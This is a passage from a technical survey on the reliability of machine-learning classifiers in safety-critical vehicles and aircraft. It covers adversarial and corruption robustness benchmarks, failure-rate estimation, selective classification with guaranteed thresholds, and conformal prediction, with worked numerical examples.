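3. It moves every value two steps in that direction, so 103 becomes 105. If a value is then more than eight steps from the original, the attack moves it back to the limit, which is 108 in this example.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made ten moves.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image, which keeps its original label. The loss also includes a term for the unchanged image, to preserve accuracy there.

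The attack makes each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may find a change that the training attack missed. Since formal proofs do not extend to large networks, randomised smoothing gets a guarantee from sampling instead. It runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ on every value, and returns the most common answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if this answer has a probability p above one half, no change to the image shorter than

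R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.58. Developers usually train the network on noisy images so that p is high.

The number of samples also limits the radius that developers can certify, because they have to estimate p from those samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 percent confidence, so the largest radius they can certify is 3.8σ. A computer that processes 1,000 images a second would need 100 seconds for one such certificate, which is too long for a moving vehicle.

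Corruption training adds random noise, blur, simulated weather or other alterations to the training images and minimises the average loss over the altered images. Each alteration therefore counts in proportion to how often the developer generates it, and the worst case gets no special weight. AugMix, for example, blends several randomly altered versions of an image and penalises the network if its predictions differ between blends.

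### Scores on the standard tests

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack searches for the most harmful change within the limit. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) compares models mainly with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and separately tests them on random corruptions such as fog and blur. The table shows the best models in its collection beside ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of small images in 10 and 100 classes.

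| Test | Disturbance | Ordinary model: clean / disturbed | Best model: clean / disturbed | Year of best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Worst case, 8/255 per value | 94.8% / 0.0% | 93.7% / 73.7% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst case, length 0.5 | 94.8% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 85.0% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst case, 8/255 per value | not listed | 75.2% / 42.7% | 2023 |
| ImageNet | Worst case, 4/255 per value | 76.5% / 0.0% | 78.6% / 59.7% | 2023 |
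| CIFAR-10 | Random corruptions | 94.8% / 73.5% | 96.6% / 92.8% | 2021 |
| ImageNet | Random corruptions | 76.7% / 39.5% | 81.4% / 67.6% | 2022 |

Some of the gain comes from better network designs. On corrupted ImageNet images, the best model that shares the ordinary model's design scores 53.3 percent, so training alone reduced the error by a factor of only 1.3.

Robustness to worst-case input changes improved quickly at first. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, published in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists a 2018 model with 44.0 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an October 2020 model with 65.9 percent. Over the next four years, robust accuracy rose by about eight percentage points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024.

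These scores also depend on the attack. Four of the defences in the 2020 table have a robust accuracy below 2 percent under AutoAttack. Bunzel gives 75.3 percent for a 2024 model, based on AutoAttack alone. RobustBench, which also accepts results from other attacks, lists the same model at 73.1 percent. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack can lower.

The size of the permitted change matters even more. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 47 percent with a permitted change of 8/255 to 22 percent with 16/255 and 11 percent with 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10 percent that guessing would achieve.

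Certified accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee, is available only for smaller changes. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet images against changes of length 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67 percent. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised these figures to 71 and 83 percent by removing the noise with an image-generating model before classification. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet image moves each brightness value by a third of a step, whereas RobustBench allows four steps per value, which corresponds to a length of up to 6.1.

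### A predicted plateau at 90 percent

To find out why robust accuracy on a test as simple as CIFAR-10 had stalled near 71 percent, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images. They fitted the losses with a learning curve that has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of images D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The floor E depends on the quality of the artificial images. The curve correctly predicted losses for two image generators that the researchers had left out of the fit. It also suggested that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. Using the curve to guide training, they reached the 73.7 percent in the table.

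With unlimited computing power and perfect artificial images, the curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90 percent. Even getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Training the record model took more than 10²¹ operations.

The floor in this forecast depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a power law without a floor, which predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations for images from one generator. The formula with a floor implies that the loss on such images can never fall below 0.56. As with ordinary learning curves, the measured range is too short to show which formula is right.

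A small experiment with people gave separate evidence for a limit. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that the record model got wrong. Assuming people would classify the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set was 90.5 percent, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. In 39 percent of the invalid images, at least two of the three people made the same wrong choice as the network.

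The two 90 percent figures may match partly by coincidence. The experiment had only three raters, and the attack targeted the network, so the results do not show how well people would handle changes designed to fool them. The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack, because attacking a different network would produce different changes.

No later entry in RobustBench's collection has beaten the 2024 record on CIFAR-10, so the forecast remains untested at higher accuracies. Newer work has examined whether robust networks categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet models gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time, but the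 design guarantees an average of 50 percent because a person's choice always matches exactly one of the two models. The results of 17 other robust models on the same images are a better test. Those models agreed with people 67 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Shared mistakes on invalid images are thus weak evidence that robust networks have come close to human vision.

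Larger models also seem to fail less often on disturbances that were not optimised to fool them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averaged failures over random changes, masks, inserted objects and other image variations, and found that a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the failure rate by about 13 percentage points. This trend cannot continue at the same rate, because it would reach zero failures at 35 billion parameters. The models studied still failed on roughly 15 to 50 percent of disturbed images, far above the rates required for safety.

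### Testing the explanations

The record model's 26.3 percent error under attack divides roughly into three parts. The model misclassifies 6.3 percent of the images even without an attack, and 7.3 percent are invalid. The remaining errors, at least 12.7 percentage points, are on recognisable images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Attacks that change an image's true class could therefore explain most of the predicted floor of 10 percent, but little more than a quarter of the present error.

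A shortage of training data explains more of the remainder. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved for an idealised problem that robust classification can need more examples than ordinary classification by a factor of about the square root of the number of input values. That factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. In the 2020 table, adding to the original 50,000 training images raised one network design's robust accuracy from 57.1 to 65.9 percent. The record model reached 73.7 percent with 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times the original number. Even if the extra data produced the whole improvement from 57.1 percent, they reduced the error by a factor of only 1.6. At that rate, halving the error again would take more than 200,000 times as many images. These results are consistent with an error rate that falls slowly as data are added and has no lower limit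 above zero.

Robustness training also reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. Among models meant to withstand a limited change to each input value, clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Some theorists consider this trade-off unavoidable. However, the best models have improved on both measures since 2018. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.1 to 93.7 percent and robust accuracy from 44.0 to 73.7 percent. The trade-off may limit what a developer can achieve with a given network and dataset, but it does not explain why robust accuracy stops at a particular value.

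Robustness to one kind of disturbance often fails to carry over to another. This limits the benefit in operation, though it does not explain a plateau on a single test. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary model correctly classified 74 percent of CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly classified only 22 to 39 percent. Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over all corruptions, with one such model scoring 82.8 percent and the ordinary model 73.5 percent. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained model scores 36.1 percent, slightly below the ordinary model's 39.5 percent.

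The same problem arises between strong and weak attacks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes language models trained to recognise spam even when an attacker adds to the text, with the goal of an attack success rate of at most 10 percent. Training with a strong attack, guided by the model's gradients, met this goal, and a model ten times larger needed about 2.6 times fewer training examples. Training with a weaker attack, which tries random words and fragments, did not meet the goal at any model size.

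### From a worst case to a failure rate

Robust accuracy cannot replace a failure probability, because it does not measure how often the images that fool a network occur. If each color value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to eight steps in either direction, about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images are possible, and the test counts a failure if the attack finds just one that fools the network.

A component could have a robust accuracy of zero and still fail very rarely under random noise. Suppose that noise with standard deviation σ affects each of an image's 3,072 brightness values independently, and that a flat boundary separates the images the network gets right from those it gets wrong. If the noise causes an error once in a million images, the boundary is 4.75σ from the original image. The noise typically has a length of about 55σ, but very little of it is in the direction of the boundary. An attacker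 who knows that direction can cause an error with a change about a twelfth as long. If the noise causes an error only once in a billion images, the attacker needs a change about a ninth as long as the noise.

High robust accuracy does not guarantee a low failure rate, because it sets an upper limit on the failure probability only if the test images are representative and every disturbance in operation stays within the tested range. Fog easily changes pixels by more than the eight brightness steps tested. Even where the limit holds, the record model's limit of 26 percent is far too high to show that a component fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

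Robustness training can increase the number of failures. In Bunzel's comparison on ImageNet, the average robust model is 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary model on clean images and 46.7 points more accurate on attacked images, assuming that ordinary models fail on every attacked image. The robust model therefore makes fewer errors than the ordinary one only if an attacker manipulates more than about 15 percent of the images. Corruption training is usually a better choice for a component that is exposed to weather and sensor noise but few attackers, because the best corruption-trained models also have high clean accuracy.

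Pai proposes a way to include robustness in the requirement for his sign detector. He would split the model's failure probability into two parts:

R = R_r + R_g

R_r covers failures caused by a lack of robustness, and R_g covers the model's other errors on new inputs. He sees a fragile model as a sign that developers have inadequately described the operational design domain and its input distribution. That distribution should include both normal and abnormal inputs, and the total must stay within the same limit. He suggests expressing R_r through the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failures, but leaves the details to future work.

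To estimate R_r, developers would first need a rule for which failures count towards it. They could count a failure if the model correctly handles the undisturbed version of the same image. An image disturbed in the field has no undisturbed version, so they would have to add disturbances to clean recordings or film the same scene twice. They would also need to know how often each disturbance occurs and how severe it is. They could then calculate R_r by multiplying each disturbance's frequency by the share of images in which it causes a failure, and adding up the results.

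For example, suppose rain is on the lens in 5 percent of images, and in 30 percent of these it hides a sign the network would otherwise have found. R_r is then 0.015. If R_g is 0.08, the total of 0.095 is just within Pai's limit of 0.1. Training on rainy images might halve R_r to 0.0075 but raise R_g to 0.09, which would make the detector slightly worse overall. Corruption benchmarks cannot replace this calculation, because they give every type and severity of corruption equal weight. The average also doesn't show that rain may stay on the lens for all twelve images of an approach. Region-weighted estimates such as those of Dong and colleagues could cover small disturbances around known images, but not rain or fog that changes the whole scene.

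### Why an attacker has no fixed rate

This calculation works for rain because rain does not depend on the network's weaknesses. Pai assumes random inputs when calculating the failure probability, and his example excludes adversarial changes made before the images reach the network. An attacker chooses inputs because they cause failures. The rate of successful attacks may be zero for years, but within days of someone publishing a working method, it may jump in every vehicle that uses the same network. Past operation is therefore weak evidence of the future rate.

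Developers can still estimate how often a specified kind of attack would succeed, which is what robust accuracy is designed to measure. But the average success rate understates the danger if the attacker can choose when to attack. If an attack succeeds on 26 percent of images and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who can try ten images has a 95 percent chance of fooling the network at least once.

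Also, few real attackers would keep to the usual limit on brightness changes. An attacker who can alter the digital image between the camera and the network could replace it entirely, and no robustness training would help. Someone outside the vehicle would more likely put a sticker on a sign, which changes a small part of the image by far more than eight brightness steps.

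## Selective classification

In selective classification, a classifier declines doubtful inputs and leaves them to a fallback, because some of its answers will be wrong however it is trained. In the tests below, this reduced the error rate on the inputs it answered by factors between 1.4 and about 180. The lowest error rate was about 7 in 10,000. Declining more inputs stops helping when the remaining wrong answers look as certain as the right ones.

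### How a classifier declines an input

The last layer of a neural network assigns each class k a number z_k. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all classes j

The highest of these values is the usual confidence score. An image with values of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a score of 0.98, and one with values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a score of 0.5. The classifier answers if the score is at least a threshold t, and declines otherwise. On N test inputs, the threshold determines two quantities:

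acceptance rate c(t) = accepted inputs / N

accepted error r(t) = wrong answers among accepted inputs / accepted inputs

Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rate and usually the error rate on accepted inputs. The risk curve plots these two rates against each other. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) shows the curve for a small network on CIFAR-10. The network misclassifies about 5 percent of images if it answers every time. If it accepts only the 80 percent with the highest scores, it misclassifies about 0.5 percent of those. Out of 10,000 images, it then declines 2,000, including about 460 it would have misclassified and about 1,540 it would have classified correctly.

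### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error

C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep networks and added a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses a version with these steps:

1. The developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds and sets aside labelled images for calibration.
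2. For each threshold, the developer counts the accepted calibration images, m, and the wrong answers among them, k.
3. The developer calculates an upper limit U on the true accepted error. U is the error rate at which k or fewer wrong answers in m would have only a small probability δ.
4. To make the limits hold for all candidates at once, the developer sets δ to the total permitted risk of a false guarantee, such as 5 percent, divided by the number of candidates.
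5. Among the thresholds whose U is below the target, the developer chooses the one that accepts the most images. If there is none, the classifier has no guaranteed threshold and declines everything.

Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration-set size on a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of 7.1 percent. The target was an error rate of at most 5 percent on accepted images. With 1,000 calibration images, the best single score accepted 84.8 percent of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05 percent of those. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores could not meet the target at any threshold.

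Correcting for many candidates raises the number of accepted images needed to show that a strict target is met. With 315 candidates, δ is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so showing an accepted error below 5 percent takes at least 171 accepted images, even if there are no errors. Showing an accepted error below 10⁻⁴ takes about 87,500 accepted images without an error, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule for a single threshold fixed in advance.

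According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the 2017 guarantee covers only one target, which the developer must specify beforehand. Gogulapati's limits hold for all candidates together, so a developer can compare several targets without weakening the guarantee. Both guarantees apply to the average over future inputs from the same distribution as the calibration images, not to an individual image or to a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain.

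### Confident errors

Suppose a classifier answers 100,000 test inputs and gets 3,000 wrong. Most of the wrong answers have low confidence scores, but 30 score as high as correct answers and are spread evenly among the 50,000 most confident answers. The last column of the table gives the highest accepted error that the test cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence.

| Acceptance rate | Accepted inputs | Wrong answers | Accepted error | Upper limit from the test |
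|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻² | 3.1 × 10⁻² |
| 50% | 50,000 | 30 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 25% | 25,000 | 15 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% | 5,000 | 3 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |

Declining the less confident half of the inputs lowers the error rate on accepted inputs by a factor of 50. Declining half of the rest removes 15 wrong answers and 24,985 right ones, so the error rate stays the same. The upper limit on that rate rises, because fewer accepted inputs remain to estimate it from. Even if a perfect confidence score left no wrong answers among those accepted, the test would show an error rate below 6 × 10⁻⁵ at an acceptance rate of 50 percent, but only below 6 × 10⁻⁴ at 5 percent.

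The floor on the accepted error in this example applies only to this particular score. Another score might separate the 30 wrong answers from the right ones. The floor also depends on the assumption that the wrong answers are spread evenly. The scores of right and wrong answers might instead follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If 7 percent of answers are wrong, and a right answer scores higher than a wrong one 92 percent of the time, which is typical of CIFAR-10 models, the accepted error keeps falling as the threshold rises, but it reaches 10⁻⁴ only when the classifier accepts about 2 percent of inputs. A test set of 10,000 images is too small to distinguish the two cases, because only about 200 accepted images would remain at that acceptance rate.

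Unfamiliar inputs are one source of confident errors. In 2019, Hein and colleagues showed that a common type of network gives highly confident answers to almost all inputs far from its training data. In such a network, the differences between the numbers z_k tend to grow in proportion to the input's distance from that data. If the highest z_k in a two-class problem exceeds the other by 5, the confidence score is 0.993. If the difference doubles to 10 for a more distant input, the score rises to 0.99995, although the training data provide less information about that input.

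Wrong test labels can create an apparent floor here too. In the example, 30 wrong labels among the 50,000 accepted inputs (0.06 percent) would explain the entire floor. Northcutt and colleagues estimated a much higher average rate of wrong labels, at least 3.3 percent, in common test sets.

### What rejection has achieved in tests

Galil and colleagues compared 523 ready-made ImageNet models, using the highest softmax value as the confidence score. The best was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its accepted error was 5 percent at an acceptance rate of 80 percent, and 1 percent at an acceptance rate of 47 percent. Only vision transformers could accept more than 30 percent of images with an error of 1 percent. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large model of another design, had an accepted error above 5 percent at every acceptance rate, although it was more accurate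 overall than some models that did much better when they could reject images.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain why EfficientNet-V2-XL's error levelled off, because the vision transformer reached a much lower error on the same test images. They could account for part of the vision transformer's remaining 1 percent error. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so a model would have to accept 60 percent of them without error to show an error rate below 10⁻⁴ on accepted images.

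In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues approach rejection from a safety engineering perspective, treating a classifier as a component that can produce a correct answer, a wrong answer or an omission. Other components can detect an omission and respond to it, but a wrong answer can spread through the system unnoticed. They therefore aim to turn as many wrong answers as possible into omissions while losing few correct ones. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023), also described turning uncontrolled failures into omissions.

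The researchers tried eight rejection rules on each classifier. Two checked whether the input resembled the training data, two set a threshold on the confidence score, and four combined both kinds of check. To simulate unexpected conditions, they rotated, recoloured or added noise to 30 percent of the test images. For tabular data, they removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data but left them in the test data.

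They report the remaining errors as a share of all inputs, so dividing that share by the acceptance rate gives the accepted error. The table shows their lowest accepted error for each of the three tabular datasets, one of their image results, and Gogulapati's result at an acceptance rate of 50 percent.

| Test | Error without rejection | Acceptance rate | Accepted error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
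| Air and oil leaks (MetroPT) | 12.6% | 71% | 0.07% | 180 times |
| CIFAR-10 images (Gogulapati) | 7.1% | 50% | 0.16% | 44 times |
| Network attacks (CICIDS18) | 12.3% | 76% | 3.0% | 4 times |
| Software errors (ARANCINO) | 6.3% | 84% | 2.0% | 3 times |
| Altered and normal photographs (STL-10) | 40.8% | 48% | 29% | 1.4 times |

The STL-10 result shows why the choice of measure matters. The share of all images that the classifier got wrong fell by about two-thirds, from 40.8 to 13.9 percent, but the classifier declined more than half of the images and got 29 percent of the rest wrong.

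The large reduction on MetroPT depended on the classifier's errors being unusually easy to detect. Almost all of them involved data that a simple decision tree could recognise as unfamiliar. One rule based on this tree declined 12.5 percent of inputs, and more than 99 percent of those would have been errors. A decision tree normally needs examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data to learn the difference, so a developer cannot expect the same success with a fault that nobody has recorded. On CICIDS18, fewer than half of the inputs that a similar rule declined would have been errors.

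A fixed confidence threshold also gave inconsistent results across classifiers. On CICIDS18, a threshold of 0.8 made one classifier decline 62 percent of inputs, while another declined 0.12 percent and made almost as many errors as it had without the threshold. A score of 0.8 means different things in different models, so developers have to set the threshold separately for each one.

### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

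An ideal score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this as a benchmark. If a classifier is correct on a share a of all inputs, its accepted error with an ideal score would be

0 for c ≤ a, and 1 − a/c for c > a

A classifier with 97 percent accuracy could therefore accept 97 percent of inputs without an error. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal and the actual result the selective classification gap, and derive an upper bound on it with five terms:

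gap(c) ≤ noise + model limits + ranking error + C · √(ln(1/δ)/n) + other losses

Noise is the Bayes error among the accepted inputs. Model limits arise when a network is too simple to learn the best possible rule. Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs. The fourth term reflects chance variation in a test with n inputs. In this term, C is a constant and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Other losses include those from incomplete training and distribution shift.

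The bound is useful for finding causes, but it is too loose to establish a low failure rate. With 10,000 test images, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the fourth term alone is 1.7 percentage points. The terms also overlap. If every input has one certain answer, the definitions imply that ranking error accounts for the entire gap in the true error rates, because an ideal score would decline exactly the inputs the classifier gets wrong. A weak model then widens the gap only by making its errors harder to recognise.

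The experiments support the broad explanation. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve than smaller ones. Results were worse for images that people had labelled inconsistently. Classifiers also fell further from the ideal curve under distribution shift, on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Rejection therefore works less well in unfamiliar conditions, where the classifier also makes more errors.

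To find out whether the confidence score missed useful information, Rabanser and Papernot trained a second network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. The second network did little better than the classifier's own confidence on CIFAR-10, but much better than an ordinary network's confidence on CIFAR-100 and the car photographs. Developers can thus improve the ranking on some tasks with information the network already has, but on others they probably need a new source, such as another sensor. These results are averages over all errors, so they are weak evidence about the few most confident ones.

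### Which choices improve the ranking

Researchers often measure ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for an ideal one. Galil and colleagues found values from 0.77 to 0.88 on ImageNet. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that a classifier is wrong on 15 percent of images. If it accepts half of its right answers, 5.0 percent of the answers it accepts are wrong at a ranking value of 0.77, and 1.7 percent at 0.88. Choosing the model with the best ranking value instead of the worst thus reduces the error by a factor of about three, far less than most safety targets would require.

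Combining several scores from one network may add little. Gogulapati compared three scores: confidence, which is the highest softmax value; entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability; and the distance between an image's internal features and the average for its predicted class. The ranking value was 0.923 for both confidence and entropy, and 0.822 for distance. Combining confidence and entropy barely improved it, and adding distance lowered it to 0.881. At the 5 percent target with 1,000 calibration images, entropy alone accepted 84.8 percent of test images, while all three scores combined accepted 80.6 percent. These results come from a single training run on one dataset, and more elaborate distance measures might do better.

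Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, have stronger support. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, an ensemble of five networks narrowed the gap more than any other method. Self-adaptive training, in which the network learns an additional "decline" class, helped slightly. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) also found ensembles to be one of the two best options on ImageNet. Galil and colleagues did not test ensembles, but found that distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs, improved ranking more than the other training methods they compared. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages 30 runs of one network with some units switched off at random, made the results worse.

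Researchers disagree about whether recalibration helps. Recalibration adjusts scores so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time. An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order cannot help, because the classifier still accepts the same inputs at any given acceptance rate. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides every z_k by the same constant T. With three or more classes, this can change the order of the scores. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one image scores higher than another when T is 1 (0.576 and 0.512) but lower when T is 3 (0.411 and 0.428).

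Galil and colleagues report that temperature scaling consistently improved ranking, but Rabanser and Papernot found that it left the gap almost unchanged on CIFAR-100. The types of model may explain the difference. Most of the models that benefited in the ImageNet study had a temperature below 1, which means their original scores were too low, whereas ordinary training tends to make scores too high.

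### Why rejection needs a fallback

Accepted error describes only the inputs that the classifier answers. To compare a component with a safety target, an engineer also has to include the declined inputs:

failure probability per demand = c · r + (1 − c) · q

Here q is the probability that the fallback fails dangerously on a declined input. In the worked example, an acceptance rate of 50 percent and a fallback that fails once in 1,000 times give a total of 3 × 10⁻⁴ + 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 8 × 10⁻⁴. Lowering the acceptance rate to 25 percent raises the total to 9 × 10⁻⁴, because the fallback is less reliable than the classifier on the additional inputs it receives. With a perfect fallback, the same change would halve the total, even though the accepted error stays the same. A classifier that declined every input would then never cause an accident, but it would be useless.

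Stopping is often a good fallback for a train, since a stationary train is normally safe. Zoppi and colleagues point out that railway equipment already exchanges regular messages and treats a component as faulty if it sends nothing for several cycles. If an obstacle detector gives no prediction for several images in a row, the control system can respond in the same way and apply the brakes. The main drawback is usually a delay.

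A car can also brake, but not for every declined image. If it did, a detector that processes ten images a second and declines 15 percent of them would trigger 5,400 emergency stops an hour. The system must therefore tolerate isolated declined images and brake only when the detector keeps declining. Waiting longer leaves less distance for stopping, and a sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision.

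For Pai's sign detector, declining to classify an image helps only if the system distinguishes "uncertain" from "no sign". If the confirmation rule treats both as a missing detection, the pilots get no alert. A separate warning that the detector is uncertain would prompt them to look for signs themselves, but they might learn to ignore it if it appeared often.

An aircraft on final approach cannot stop, so if a learned component that locates the runway abstains, the pilots have to land without it or go around (climb away and try again). A go-around uses fuel and adds workload, and the component may abstain again if fog caused the first abstention. Abstaining may be safer than giving a wrong answer at an altitude where the pilots can still see the runway and have time to take over, but in fog a few seconds before touchdown, they may not have the view or the time they need.

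## Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers that omits the true one with a probability of at most α, which the developer chooses. This guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, whereas a selective classifier may have no threshold that meets its error target. But if α is too small for the number of labelled examples, the sets contain every possible answer and provide no information.

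### From scores to a prediction set

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. The method needs a trained model and a separate set of n labelled calibration cases. Suppose a classifier distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists and posts, and a developer has nine calibration images and chooses α = 0.1.

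1. The developer gives each calibration image a score that is high when the model is badly wrong. A common choice is one minus the softmax value of the true class. If an image shows a cyclist and the model gives "cyclist" a value of 0.80, the score is 0.20.
2. The developer sorts the scores. In this example they are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.70.
3. The threshold q is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counted from the lowest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here the rank is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so q is 0.70.
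4. For a new image, the prediction set contains every class whose score would be at most q. With q = 0.70, these are the classes with a softmax value of at least 0.30.

A clear image with values of 0.97 for "pedestrian", 0.02 for "cyclist" and 0.01 for "post" gets a set containing only "pedestrian". An unclear image with values of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets a set containing both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and a car can slow down for either.

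The same steps work for numerical estimates. If a model estimates the distance to an obstacle, the score can be the size of its error, and the prediction set is then an interval. With a threshold of 4 metres, an estimate of 50 metres gives an interval of 46 to 54 metres.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Images that a developer picks at random from an archive without putting any back are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

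The proof is short. The new image's true class also has a score, which nobody knows yet. If the ten images are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the unknown score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The prediction set leaves out the true class only if this score is above q, and therefore the highest of the ten. The probability of that is one in ten. For other values of n and α, the same argument gives

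1 − α ≤ P(set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The probability in the middle is the coverage. The upper limit holds only if there are no ties.

The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random selections of classes, large enough to reach the guaranteed coverage. Conformal prediction therefore leaves the model's errors in place and only adds other answers to the sets until they omit the true answer no more often than the guarantee allows.

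### How small α can be

With nine calibration images and α = 0.05, the rank in step 3 is 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) by convention sets the threshold to infinity in this case, so the set contains every class. The set can exclude a class only if α is at least 1/(n + 1), which means n must be at least 1/α − 1. The table compares this minimum number of calibration images with the number of failure-free tests that the 3/n rule requires for the same limit.

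| Error probability | Calibration cases for an informative set | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 300 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 3 billion |

At this minimum, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so a single odd case can determine it. Wrong labels are especially harmful. At the average rate that Northcutt and colleagues estimated, about 330 of 9,999 calibration cases are mislabeled. A clear picture of a pedestrian labeled "post" gets a score close to 1, and with a threshold that high, the prediction sets contain almost every class. Correcting the labels helps, but also removing genuine cases because their scores are high invalidates the guarantee.

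Sets also grow when the model makes confident errors. The classifier in the worked example on selective classification gives 30 wrong answers among its 50,000 most confident. Suppose it has only two classes, "sign" and "no sign", so that a set with both answers amounts to declining the input. With α = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the classifier gives a single answer for half of all inputs, and with α = 3 × 10⁻⁵, for only 5 percent. In both cases, 6 in 10,000 of the single answers are wrong.

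A system that acts only on single answers therefore cannot assume that those answers have an error rate of α. Their error rate can be as high as α divided by the share of inputs that get a single answer. If α is 1 percent and a fifth of inputs get a single answer, up to 5 percent of those answers may be wrong.

### The spread between calibration sets

Conformal prediction appears to need only a third as many cases as failure-free testing because its guarantee is weaker. The promised coverage is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The developer has only one, which may produce a threshold that is too low. Vladimir Vovk showed that the actual coverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

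With α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration cases, the actual coverage is typically between 88 and 92 percent, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes. The spread is much larger relative to α at the smallest α that the number of calibration cases allows. With α = 10⁻⁴ and 9,999 cases, l is 1, and the actual error probability exceeds x with probability (1 − x)⁹⁹⁹⁹. It therefore has a 37 percent chance of exceeding 10⁻⁴ and a 5 percent chance of exceeding 3 × 10⁻⁴.

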